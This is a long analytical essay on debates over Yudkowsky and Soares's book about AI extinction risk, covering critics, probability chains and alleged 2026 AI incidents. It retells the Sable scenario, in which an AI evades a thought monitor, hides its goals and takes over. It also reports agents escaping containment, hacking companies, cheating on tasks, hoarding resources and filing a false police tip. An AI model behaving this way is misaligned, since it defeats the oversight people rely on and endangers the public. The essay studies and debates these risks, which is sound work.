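Adelstein's best point is that AI developers can look ahead. Evolution couldn't prepare people for contraception, but developers want their systems to behave well in new situations and can train them in many environments. Harms agrees that this is a real advantage but doubts companies will use it well enough. Harms imagines a person who lives on as a computer program and edits himself until he wants only to work as an accountant. Almost nothing in a language model's training covers how to treat such a being, just as our ancestors never encountered condoms.

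Adelstein also argues that evolution selected for having offspring, not for caring about having them, so it is no surprise that people don't care. Harms replies that the same is true of reinforcement learning, because the reward depends on what a system does, not why. Asked what in an AI corresponds to people's liking for sex, he lists habits that accompany good behaviour in training but would make bad ultimate goals, such as politeness, telling people what they want to hear and getting them to press the like button.

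A related dispute concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training. Adelstein thinks there is a 70% chance that roughly this kind of training will be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Harms answers that if slaveholders had done the rating, the AI would have learned to argue for slavery. When a rater's opinion is wrong, the ratings reward flattery. This is a good reason to expect some faults in a model's values, but concluding that the model would kill people takes a further argument. The one Harms gives is that in most training tasks, a system that runs out of time or computing power does worse, so if lessons from training carry over to new situations, a preference for resources and safety should too.

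Barnett and his colleagues stress that evolution changes only DNA, a compact recipe for building a brain, while AI training directly adjusts every connection in the network. One reader of their essay replied that developers choose a way to score the outputs and a rule for updating the connections, not the connections themselves. The reader added that both are short enough to fit in DNA, and that developers know little about what the result will be.

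The authors also make their point without evolution. In the book's online supplement, they describe an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might end up caring about red barns, smooth movements of its arm, approving looks or bright colours, since caring about any of these would get the barn painted. Developers can see in training that a system behaves well in the cases they tried, but many different motives could produce that behaviour.

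This is correct, and it refutes the idea that good behaviour in training guarantees good motives. But as with Yudkowsky's earlier argument from the number of possible minds, we can't infer from it how likely bad motives are, because training may favour some motives heavily over others. Evolution is a single case, and it had no designer who inspected the results and tried again. Selective breeding does have one and has produced many tame animals, although no breeder has had to deal with an animal smarter than himself. William MacAskill, another reviewer, thinks evolution is a good way to show a layperson that training doesn't automatically produce what one trained for, but a bad guide to how difficult alignment is. The thesis that *everyone* dies depends on using evolution as a guide to that difficulty.

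### Predicting the end without the path

The book's other main device is to distinguish easy predictions from hard ones. The authors say they can't predict when superintelligence will arrive or how it would defeat humanity, but that the outcome is "an easy call". Similarly, a beginner who plays a leading chess program can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win.

The chess prediction has strong support. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 800 points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−800/400)), or about 99% of the points. People trust this because the ratings come from many games. Both players also start with the same pieces, and a large enough handicap would change the result. Everyone also knows that the program is trying to win. If it might instead be playing for a long game or a pretty pattern of pawns, we couldn't predict from its superior skill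 who would be checkmated.

In the case of AI, there is no record of past contests, and people start with nearly all the resources. The AI's goal is also unknown, so the prediction depends on the book's earlier claim that almost any goal would lead an AI to remove us. If that claim is wrong, the prediction fails, however intelligent the AI is.

In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist Kaveh (2026) accepts that a misaligned superintelligence is possible, but complains that writers who predict extinction spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and two or three vague paragraphs on the killing. One can be sure of losing to a better chess player without knowing how, but Kaveh argues that an AI acting in the physical world would have to haul huge amounts of material across the globe and prepare a worldwide attack without anyone noticing. The essay is mainly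 about the AI 2027 scenario, which sets a date, and slow logistics are a stronger objection to a takeover by 2030 than to one at no particular time.

Adelstein similarly objects that John von Neumann, perhaps the cleverest person who ever lived, couldn't have taken over the world, especially if he had been a mind in a computer with no body. He gives a 20% chance that even a superintelligence couldn't do it. Harms replies that software can copy itself almost instantly, operate machines anywhere and earn money to hire people. Humans needed ambition, teamwork, capital and labour as well as intelligence to conquer the Earth, and an AI could have all of these. It could also take over without a war, by outcompeting people economically or persuading them to hand over control. Having more separate routes to takeover makes it matter less that nobody can say which one an AI would take. The prediction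 that an AI could take over is therefore reasonable for a system far more capable than all of humanity and well supplied with machines, but not for every superhuman AI.

The middle of the book describes one possible path to human extinction, which the authors present only as an example. A company called DeepAI runs its new system, Sable, on all its chips at once to solve mathematical problems. A smaller AI watches for forbidden thoughts, such as plans for self-improvement, but Sable develops a way of thinking that the monitor doesn't recognise. Sable hides its new aims in the weaker version that DeepAI sells to the public. Copies of that version find one another, steal cryptocurrency and rent computers. They later release a virus that feels like a light cold but gives each victim an average of twelve kinds of cancer. People give Sable more and more computing power in return for cures, until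 it no longer needs humans.

The caveat follows the Sequences, since a story with this many details is far less probable than its ending. Alexander objects to one detail, an invented technique that makes a system much cleverer when it runs on more chips, which is why Sable suddenly becomes dangerous. If Yudkowsky and Soares consider such a jump likely, he writes, they should have defended it, because it separates them from people who expect many competing AIs to improve over several years. If they don't, the invention merely tilts the story in their favour. In a gradual version, people would have time to notice the danger and act, so the ending does depend on this detail.

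### Whether the case has kept up with deep learning

In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier extends this complaint to Yudkowsky and Soares's method. Collier, a rationalist who worries about AI herself, argues that they can't update their priors, the failing that Yudkowsky taught his readers to avoid. In 2008 he expected programmers to write AI by hand and had little faith in neural networks, which he has since admitted was a mistake. Today's systems are neural networks, and he has reached the same conclusion about their danger.

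Collier points out that the book treats the fact that AIs are grown rather than crafted as a reason to expect alien values, whereas in 2006 Yudkowsky expected much the same result from crafted AIs, because their values would shift as they rewrote themselves. By conservation of expected evidence, learning that AIs are grown can raise the estimated danger only if learning that they are crafted would have lowered it. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that it would have, slightly, since someone who writes the code at least has a chance to write in the right goal. That answer would be consistent, but it would mean that the conclusion depends little on how AIs are made and that the book's chapter on growing them is a minor part of the case.

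Collier describes the thesis as "selectively permeable to evidence". The authors use Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage in 2023, as an example of AI growing into an alien shape, but they don't mention that developers soon made such outbursts very rare. Collier adds that acting like a jealous girlfriend isn't very alien, and that chatbots flatter people for the familiar reason that flattery keeps customers. MacAskill also thought the authors had revised their case too little in light of deep learning. The philosopher David Thorstad began a series of blog posts on the book. He had earlier argued in an academic paper that advocates of an intelligence explosion hadn't justified the growth it requires.

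Alexander found one chapter out of date for a reason that supports the authors' case. It explains how an AI might escape from a computer without internet access, because sceptics in about 2005 said that nobody would be foolish enough to connect an AI to the internet. Companies now do so routinely.

Collier thinks the book's most important gap is its treatment of fast takeoff. She counts two sentences about it in the introduction and no defence of it anywhere. If AI improves in small steps, engineers can learn from each system before they build the next, and it is no longer clear why they get only one try. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. A podcast remark of his, quoted by Harms, suggests this is because a method may pass every test while a system is too weak to kill anyone, and still fail once the system's safety depends on the method having worked. However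 slowly AI gets there, some system has to be the first that could take over.

That answers part of the objection. But the speed of progress determines how closely the last harmless system resembles the first dangerous one. If only a month of ordinary progress separates them, tests on the earlier one should reveal a good deal about the later one, unless it has learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. Without a sudden jump, Yudkowsky and Soares can still argue that the risk is serious, but near-certainty is much harder to defend. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply from another rationalist, agrees with Collier that such details matter but prefers Alexander's review because it kept the larger picture in view.

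### A claim about the world or a level of confidence

Adelstein estimates a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone. He considers five things that could prevent this: nobody ever builds such AI (10%), ordinary training makes it safe (70%), better methods make it safe (70%), a near miss leads people to shut it down (60%), or it can't win (20%). Multiplying the chances that each one fails gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026. Harms thinks this way of reasoning almost guarantees a low estimate. Adelstein calls even a 2.6% risk insane, since it makes AI more likely to kill you than a car accident, and he urges readers to work on alignment.

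Harms's more interesting reply is that Adelstein mistakes the kind of claim the book makes. Adelstein faults the authors for not justifying extreme confidence, but their thesis is that everyone will die, not that readers should be more than 90% sure of it. The authors' pessimism comes from years of looking for a solution and not finding one, and a short book can't convey that experience. Harms says that a non-expert who finishes it as pessimistic as the authors is making a mistake. Rejecting an idea because one book's evidence is inconclusive confuses a fault in the evidence with a fault in the idea.

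Shariatmadari (2025), in the Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalled Yudkowsky's forecast that nanotechnology would bring ruin by 2010 and other failed warnings, from Malthus to the millennium bug. He observed that a person can be overconfident, inconsistent and a serial doom-monger and still be right.

The distinction is sound, and it protects the thesis from arguments that are only about its authors' temperament. But confidence still matters, because calling something an easy call expresses confidence, and the authors ask governments to risk war on that basis. In his *Book Review*, Zvi Mowshowitz gives a less certain version of the thesis. He amends the title to "everyone (probably) dies" and still concludes that building superintelligence under present conditions would be very unwise.

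An exchange with MacAskill addressed how low the probability of ruin could be and still justify a worldwide halt. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that anyone who is less than 90% sure that all will go well is accepting a double-digit chance of ruin, which ought to be intolerable. MacAskill answered that neither the book nor his review was about a 10% chance. He knew of nobody who believed both that the chance of ruin is 10% and that a worldwide halt is the only workable way to reduce it. He prefers to try many measures that each help a little. Someone who thinks most of those measures would fail has a reason to want a halt even at 10%, so the choice depends on both the size of the risk and whether other measures would work. Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, treats the book's thesis as unproven but not refuted.

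Alexander suspects that many people have an unstated reason for rejecting the thesis, which is that it isn't obviously true and accepting it would mean inconvenient changes to everything. He admits to treating claims about falling sperm counts and dying insects the same way. This habit often works well. Fear of overpopulation led governments to sterilise millions of people by force, and a bigger response would have been worse. But in early 2020 the same habit kept people calm about a virus that was plainly going to spread. Alexander knows of no simple rule for telling these cases apart. He thinks warnings about AI deserve more concern than most, partly because people may be unable to react once the danger arrives.

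### The incidents of 2026

On the first anniversary of the book's publication, Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Duncan Sabien reviewed the past year in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026). Much had happened that a reader of the book might have taken for fiction. In the spring, Anthropic found that its model Mythos could hack at the level of a nation state. By their account, AI agents at OpenAI got loose inside the company from May, then reached the internet, and in July broke into other companies' systems. Swarms of agents worked together to cheat on their tasks and acquire resources, and some of them investigated their own mortality. OpenAI disclosed part of this at the end of July, and in August the public learned that the situation was much worse than the company had implied.

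AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of news reports, lists an October report by Anthropic on unintended actions by its Claude agents, which had submitted 20 visa forms and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

These incidents are evidence against the view that present methods already produce reliably well-behaved AI. Adelstein had written that existing models were "nice and friendly", and Collier had written that current techniques dealt reasonably well with hostile behaviour. Harms had argued that the models only looked friendly because they were too weak to do much harm. He expected them to gather power and avoid shutdown in small, local ways first, and the agents' pursuit of resources fits that well.

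But other people expected trouble of this kind without expecting extinction. Researchers have known for decades that learning programs exploit their rewards. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a program for steering a simulated bicycle towards a goal and forgot to penalise it for steering away, so it rode in circles. AI 2027, whose scenario is more gradual than Sable's, also predicted that AIs would misbehave visibly while people could still catch them. Ben Recht (2026), in *The Reverent in the Right*, points to older critics of the industry, such as the writer Ted Chiang, who saw fears of a godlike AI as a way for engineers to avoid thinking about capitalism and corporate power. Recht thinks their criticisms have held up too, and that a correct prediction doesn't show that the forecaster has special insight. Those critics would expect a company to be slow to admit its failures.

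Suppose someone gives a 10% credence to the book's view that doom is nearly certain, 40% to the view that AI is dangerous but manageable, and 50% to the view that ordinary training makes it safe, and that a year like 2026 was 80% likely under each of the first two views and 30% likely under the third. After such a year, the credences should be about 15%, 58% and 27%. The optimistic view loses nearly half its support, but the manageable view is still four times as likely as near-certain doom. If anything, the incidents fit the manageable view better, because Sable hides until it is ready to win, whereas the real agents were caught when they could do only limited damage.

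The Changing Lanes reviewer had criticised the book for not establishing that AIs want things. In 2026 the reviewer added a note about an experiment, reported by Anthropic, that bears more directly on this question. Models were asked to grade transcripts and told that a bad grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author. They gave good grades about 74% of the time. When they were told that *good* grades would lead to punishment, they gave good grades 3% of the time. So the models let the consequences for someone else override the task, which looks like a preference and supports the book's third chapter. But a soft-hearted human examiner would have the same preference, so the result gives little support to the claim that an AI's values will be alien.

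Adelstein hoped that a near miss would make people stop, and he had told Harms that the first murder by an AI, or a long-running criminal enterprise, might be enough. Harms expected governments to respond to a serious warning by taking over the research and racing one another. The year's events only partly tested these forecasts, because no AI has committed a murder and the break-ins in July fell short of what Adelstein had in mind. The response so far has been modest. Anthropic cut its internal evaluations off from the internet, and Microsoft's chief executive called for an "emergency brake" on AI, but there is no worldwide ban.

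## Pinker, Alexander and the charge of long chains of assumptions

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who had argued against fears of AI in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), remained unconvinced after the incidents of 2026. On 20 September Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), where he called such debates a spectator sport that rewards zingers and set out his arguments in writing. Alexander answered them on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026), and Pinker replied at length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026).

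Alexander called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable and joked that he had proposed a debate only because California forbids duels. Pinker apologised for any offence but stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous. Both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it. They disagree about the risk of extinction, which Alexander has put at between one in five and one in three.

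### Intelligence

Pinker complains that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. In his view, it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting, so no amount of cleverness would make it omniscient.

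Alexander replies that he needs only the everyday meaning of "intelligence". GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, a later model will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point a model will be more intelligent than people. He also defends placing intelligence on a single scale. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Researchers have found a similar pattern in rats, primates and birds. Among language models, the ones that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in either.

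These correlations are good evidence that a model's abilities improve together, but they have less bearing on Pinker's point about experiments. AI's most spectacular successes have come in mathematics, where a proof needs no laboratory. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes one from that November, when a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. An AI that wanted to design a virus or a new kind of factory would still have to try things out and wait for the results, which could slow it down a good deal. But an AI far short of omniscience could still be much better than people at choosing which experiments to run.

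Alexander's best evidence comes from Pinker's own record. According to Alexander, Pinker began doubting in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI would get much more intelligent. In 2022 the two took part in a long email argument about GPT-3. Scott Aaronson, who was also involved, wrote in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that Pinker and Gary Marcus were more impressed by the model's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Marcus had noticed that it couldn't say how many trophies were on a table if someone put down two and then added another. Pinker guessed that larger models would still get such questions wrong. Alexander predicted that they would get them right, and GPT-4 did.

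In February 2023 Pinker pointed out that chatbots couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and in the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. They have done so on at least one measure, METR's time horizon, which is the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 50% reliability. It has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024, according to Williams.

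Pinker repeatedly and wrongly treated a current model's mistakes as a limit on what later models could do, so his opinion about what AI can't do deserves less weight. Alexander's extrapolation also has a gap, because it assumes that improvement will continue past the human level. He grants that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a good argument that this will happen just below the human level. In mathematics, AI has already passed the point where a sceptic might have expected it to level off.

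### Goals

None of this affects Pinker's argument about motives, which doesn't depend on AI staying weak. In *Enlightenment Now* he wrote that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and that being clever doesn't determine the end. He argued that natural selection made humans both clever and domineering, and that an engineer has no need to copy the second trait. In the 2022 exchange he mocked people for "imagining that an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination".

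Yudkowsky agrees that intelligence brings no particular goals with it, but he worries that nearly any goal leads to gathering resources, an idea AI researchers call instrumental convergence. For example, a program that manages a company's advertising could seek a bigger budget without enjoying power. Commenters on the 2022 exchange were dismayed that Pinker seemed not to know of instrumental convergence.

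In his letter, Alexander also claims that a machine can have goals its builders never intended, according to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire written in Rand's voice. The machine may learn the wrong lesson from its training, or find a shortcut to its reward. The agents that broke into other companies' systems in July 2026 fit this account better than Pinker's picture of AI as a tool, because they sought resources even though nobody had given them a desire to dominate.

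The mathematician Timothy Gowers once made an objection close to Pinker's. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky and argued mainly that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. The recording never appeared. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) sorts the debate into layers, with the arguments that occur to people at once at the bottom, the standard rejoinders above them, and so on. He now puts his own earlier arguments in the bottom layer and suspects that this is why the conversation didn't interest Yudkowsky. He has since learned the rejoinders but is still very unsure how worried to be.

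Pinker's argument that AI depends on people is better than his argument about domination. AI runs on chips that people make and electricity that people generate, and he regards this dependence as insurance against an apocalypse. Alexander expects people to hand over control of both voluntarily. AI 2027, the scenario that Alexander co-wrote and Pinker quotes at the start of his November essay, takes the dependence into account. Its AI spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels before it releases biological weapons, since an AI that killed its engineers too early would not survive. But the protection lasts only as long as the work needs people, and companies save money by automating it. If Pinker is right about the dependence, we are safe for now, and it would be useful to track how much of the chip industry still needs human workers.

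### The charge about method

In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker also thought the scenarios undermined themselves because they require humans brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine and foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. He distrusts the numbers too, and calls Alexander's estimates "moods with decimal points". In his November essay, he points out that Alexander's odds of extinction are higher than a betting market's odds of Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. He means this to sound absurd, but the comparison makes sense only if Alexander's figure is a probability like any other.

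Pinker had made the broader complaint most clearly in 2023, in emails to the writer Richard Hanania. He wrote that rationalists and effective altruists share a bad habit of starting with a couple of assumptions, adding one dubious assumption after another, and ending up far from anything experience could support. He said this "exponentiates our ignorance with each link in the chain of hypotheticals" and ignores the countless small obstacles that real plans run into. Hanania explains in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* that the discussion began with his own article on diminishing returns to intelligence. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted part of the discussion in *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, where the blogger commented that their own view was not far from Pinker's. Karnofsky had similar worries about sequence thinking.

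Pinker called the habit an occupational hazard of a community that prides itself on brainpower. That doesn't explain why so many people outside the community are worried. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Most of the researchers were academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. They may all be wrong, but few of them can have got their views from LessWrong.

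Pinker's arithmetic is correct. If an argument needs five independent assumptions and each is 80% likely, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. The case for AI risk that Yudkowsky made in the Sequences has about five steps. Anyone who is 95% sure of the conclusion because of that argument has to be about 99% sure of each step, on average, and few of the steps are that certain.

### Carlsmith's six premises

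The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to do this calculation openly in his report for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He breaks the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming that the premises before it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that outperforms them at important tasks, makes plans and understands how to gain power | 65% | 65% |
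| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

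Carlsmith therefore put the risk at about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10%. Changing just two of the probabilities can double the estimate. Raising the probability that such AI is feasible from 65% to 90%, and the probability that safe versions are much harder to build from 40% to 60%, gives 10.7% if the others stay the same.

This is the kind of chain Pinker objects to, and even with every doubtful step marked as doubtful, it gives a one in twenty chance of existential catastrophe. Multiplying uncertain premises is a reason to reject near-certainty of doom, but not to call doom preposterous. Someone who wanted six premises to yield one in a thousand would have to give them about 32% each, on average, and would need reasons for figures that low.

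### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks calculations like Carlsmith's usually give too low a probability, and calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. His favourite example is an article from August 2015 by the election forecaster Nate Silver, "Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom". Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate, from the early free-for-all to the party convention. He assumed that Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each, making his overall chance 1 in 64, or about 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year.

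One surprise doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, since things with a 2% chance do happen. The way Silver got the figure is easier to criticise. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump's support was solid and an 80% chance that it was a fad, and that a solid candidate survives each stage 90% of the time and a fad 40% of the time. His chance at the opening stage is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 50%, just as Silver said. But surviving it is evidence that his support is solid, so his chance at the next stage is 58%, then 68%, and by the last stage 87%. His chance of surviving all six is

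0.2 × 0.9^6 + 0.8 × 0.4^6 ≈ 11%,

about seven times the figure that comes from writing 50% every time. Silver's stages were fine, but he judged the later ones as if Trump had learned nothing about his own strength, and neither had anyone else, from getting that far.

People are also reluctant to write down numbers close to 100%. If ten steps really have a 97% chance each, all ten together have a 74% chance. Someone who writes 85% for each because 97% sounds arrogant will get 20%. Splitting a step into several parts and understating the probability of each can lower the answer further.

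The other part of the fallacy is forgetting that an outcome can happen in more than one way. Trump came second in Iowa and still won. Carlsmith's premises cover only one route, in which AI systems seek power of their own accord. They leave out others, such as people deliberately using AI to make a plague. If all the other routes together had a 3% chance, independently of his 5%, the total would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.97, or about 8%. Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman, in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), classify the ways AI might kill everyone and give example scenarios for each class. Gowers had planned to write about this paper. He reports that Tsimerman, immediately after receiving a Fields Medal in 2026, announced he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety.

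Nate Soares made Yudkowsky's objection to Carlsmith directly, in comments on the report. The warning is fair, but it doesn't show how far off Carlsmith's numbers are. Carlsmith did state his probabilities conditionally, and success at one stage doesn't always make the next more likely. A candidate who survives scrutiny is probably strong. But if AI systems had just done a trillion dollars of damage, governments and companies would be alarmed and start switching systems off, so 40% for what follows isn't obviously too low. The fallacy also doesn't justify refusing to multiply at all. A prediction that really needs six things to happen is less likely than any one of them, as Yudkowsky explained in his writing on the conjunction fallacy.

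### The optimist's chain

Survival can also be broken into stages, as Soares did in July 2022 in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He argued that for things to go well, researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, the organisation that builds the AI has to be run well enough to use the solution, and the rest of the world has to be in a state that allows it to. If each of these has a 60% chance, which is not a gloomy estimate, the chance of a good outcome is 22%.

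So the same future can look 5% or 78% likely to end badly, depending on which outcome someone divides into steps. Pinker's optimism involves such a chain, since he relies on people testing their machines before trusting them, and they would have to do it every time. Suppose companies release 200 very powerful systems and each has an independent 99.5% chance of being safe. The chance that all of them are safe is 0.995^200, or about 37%.

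Whether that matters depends on what happens after a failure. If every unsafe system is fatal, humanity's chance of survival is 37%. If people catch and correct nineteen out of twenty unsafe systems in time, each release carries a 0.025% chance of disaster, and the chance of getting through all 200 is 95%. Someone who thinks mistakes with AI can be corrected will therefore see extinction as the outcome that needs many things to go wrong in a row, while those who think a single mistake could be final will say the same of survival, since every release would have to go right. Neither view is a fallacy, and more careful multiplication won't settle the disagreement. It depends on how fast AI improves and whether people would notice an unsafe system early, which Yudkowsky and his critics already argue about.

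### Forces without limits

Katja Grace has suggested that rationalists often make the opposite mistake to the one Yudkowsky describes. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she offered a "weak guess" that in thinking about AI risk "any force that isn't zero is taken to be arbitrarily intense". If there is some pressure for AI systems to become agents, people assume that they will very quickly become extreme agents. If AI can help to improve AI, people assume that the feedback must be explosive. They treat rules that wouldn't stop every dangerous project, and delays that can't last for ever, as worthless. She added that this diagnosis might be very unfair.

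Grace understands the arguments, since she had herself defended the view that coherence is a force that pushes AI towards having goals. Her point is that such a force can be weak or strong. An imperfect rule can still reduce the risk substantially. If ten dangerous projects each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 40%. A rule that stopped only five of them would cut this to 23%.

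The habit she describes would produce high estimates in much the same way that the multiple-stage fallacy produces low ones. Someone who thinks each of five steps is 80% likely, but treats each as settled because the pressure behind it is real, has turned a 33% chance into a certainty. Arguments that list many routes to disaster can be misused in the same way. An AI might have a dozen ways to take over, but people also have many ways to notice and resist it, and a single weakness, such as needing a power supply, could spoil several of its plans at once.

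### Why estimates differ so much

Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), describe four ways humanity could survive. Scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity bans the research, or powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy us, or people can reliably detect and disable any system that does have such goals. Doom requires all four to fail. Someone who gives each a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have failed, gets a 6% chance of doom. Someone who gives each a 20% chance gets 41%. Moderate disagreements about each possibility therefore produce a large disagreement about the chance of doom, which is one reason thoughtful people's estimates can differ so much without anyone having made a mistake.

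Some of the disagreement comes from not knowing the arguments. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that they fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. This agrees with Gowers's account of his own bottom-layer arguments. But people who find AI risk implausible also have less reason to read about it, so the survey doesn't show that more reading would have worried them.

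Williams, a philosopher who leans towards the sceptics, separates three claims that people who expect superintelligence soon tend to make together. They claim that AI will do most of the work of improving AI within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human at nearly everything, and that those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. He starts out doubtful of all three, since extraordinary things rarely happen and these would be the fastest changes in history. But he doesn't think any of the sceptical arguments is decisive. At most, he says, the good ones show that progress will be slower, more uneven and less dramatic than enthusiasts expect, and they give no reason to doubt its direction.

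He also mentions a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of AI 2027, wrote in 2021 about the following five years of AI. It relied on a series of hypotheticals of the kind Pinker distrusts, yet it has held up surprisingly well. It was always unlikely to be right in every detail, but it could be a useful guide even with some details wrong. The same is true of AI 2027, which predicted only moderately faster progress for 2025 than actually occurred.

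Some links in the chain can now be measured, such as whether AI speeds up its own development. In November 2026 METR judged that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. For the later links, Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI forecasters predict smaller disasters as well as enormous ones, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. Forecasts of the smaller disasters can be checked because people would survive them. If AI systems were widely used for years without causing harm on that scale, Carlsmith's 65% for a trillion dollars of damage would start to look too high. Pinker would have a harder time calling the rest of the chain imaginary if the losses kept growing.

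## Whether the community's failures count against its arguments

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than a hundred million views within a day. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan.

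*Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), a profile that draws on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, describes Coxon as a mathematician who read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and joined London's rationalist community after leaving Cambridge. He still identifies with rationalist thinking, but not with some common rationalist habits, such as polyamory.

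In *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, Josh Marshall, founder of the political news site Talking Points Memo, describes the popular versions of rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions) as a mix of "absurd and nonsensical ideas". He is troubled that so many people who fear AI belong to these circles, but he adds that the absurdity of their ideas doesn't mean AI is fine.

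Marshall says he lacks the knowledge to judge the technical questions. Someone in that position has to rely partly on what is known about the people giving the warning, so his unease is reasonable. How uneasy he should be depends on what is wrong with the community and whether the same faults affect its arguments about AI.

### Complaints about the community

The software engineer Ian Duncan made one of the harshest attacks that month. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) describes a social scene in which friendships, funding and love affairs connect the AI companies, the safety institutes and the foundations that pay for much of the research, though it doesn't allege a conspiracy. According to a summary that the Chinese site Huxiu (2026) published with its translation, Duncan concludes that Coxon's warning may well be sincere, but that the people who assess AI and the people they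 assess belong to one circle of forty or fifty acquaintances, with no rules about conflicts of interest. The remedies listed in the summary are compulsory disclosure of interests, independent replication and outside oversight. This complaint would be fair even if everything the circle believes about AI were true.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes a milder version of the charge. Researchers worried about extinction built their own intellectual community outside the universities. This freed them from academia's burdens, but they may also have lost some of its strengths. A network analysis of more than 6,000 papers found only fragile links between research on AI safety and research on AI ethics, which focuses on present harms such as discrimination. People in the two fields could correct each other's mistakes, but they seldom work together.

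Private vocabulary adds to the separation. *Asterisk Mag 08 Communities*, a summary of an issue of the magazine Asterisk, describes an essay by Sheon Han, who thinks the rationalist blogs risk stagnation because they use insular jargon and keep repeating the same ideas. Every field needs some technical terms, but a newcomer who has learned to talk about priors, takeoff and p(doom) can sound competent without being able to judge an argument. The jargon may also keep qualified outsiders from understanding the argument well enough to judge it. In a small group where everyone knows everyone, people also tend to judge a claim by the reputation of whoever makes it, as Garfinkel complained they did with Yudkowsky.

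### Taking ideas seriously

Some groups on the community's fringe did serious harm. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people connected with such groups. Some were Brennan's exes and former clients, which made them unusually frank but meant Brennan was not a detached observer. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. The best known are the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists linked to six violent deaths. At another, Leverage Research, staff broke one another down in "debugging" sessions that lasted for hours.

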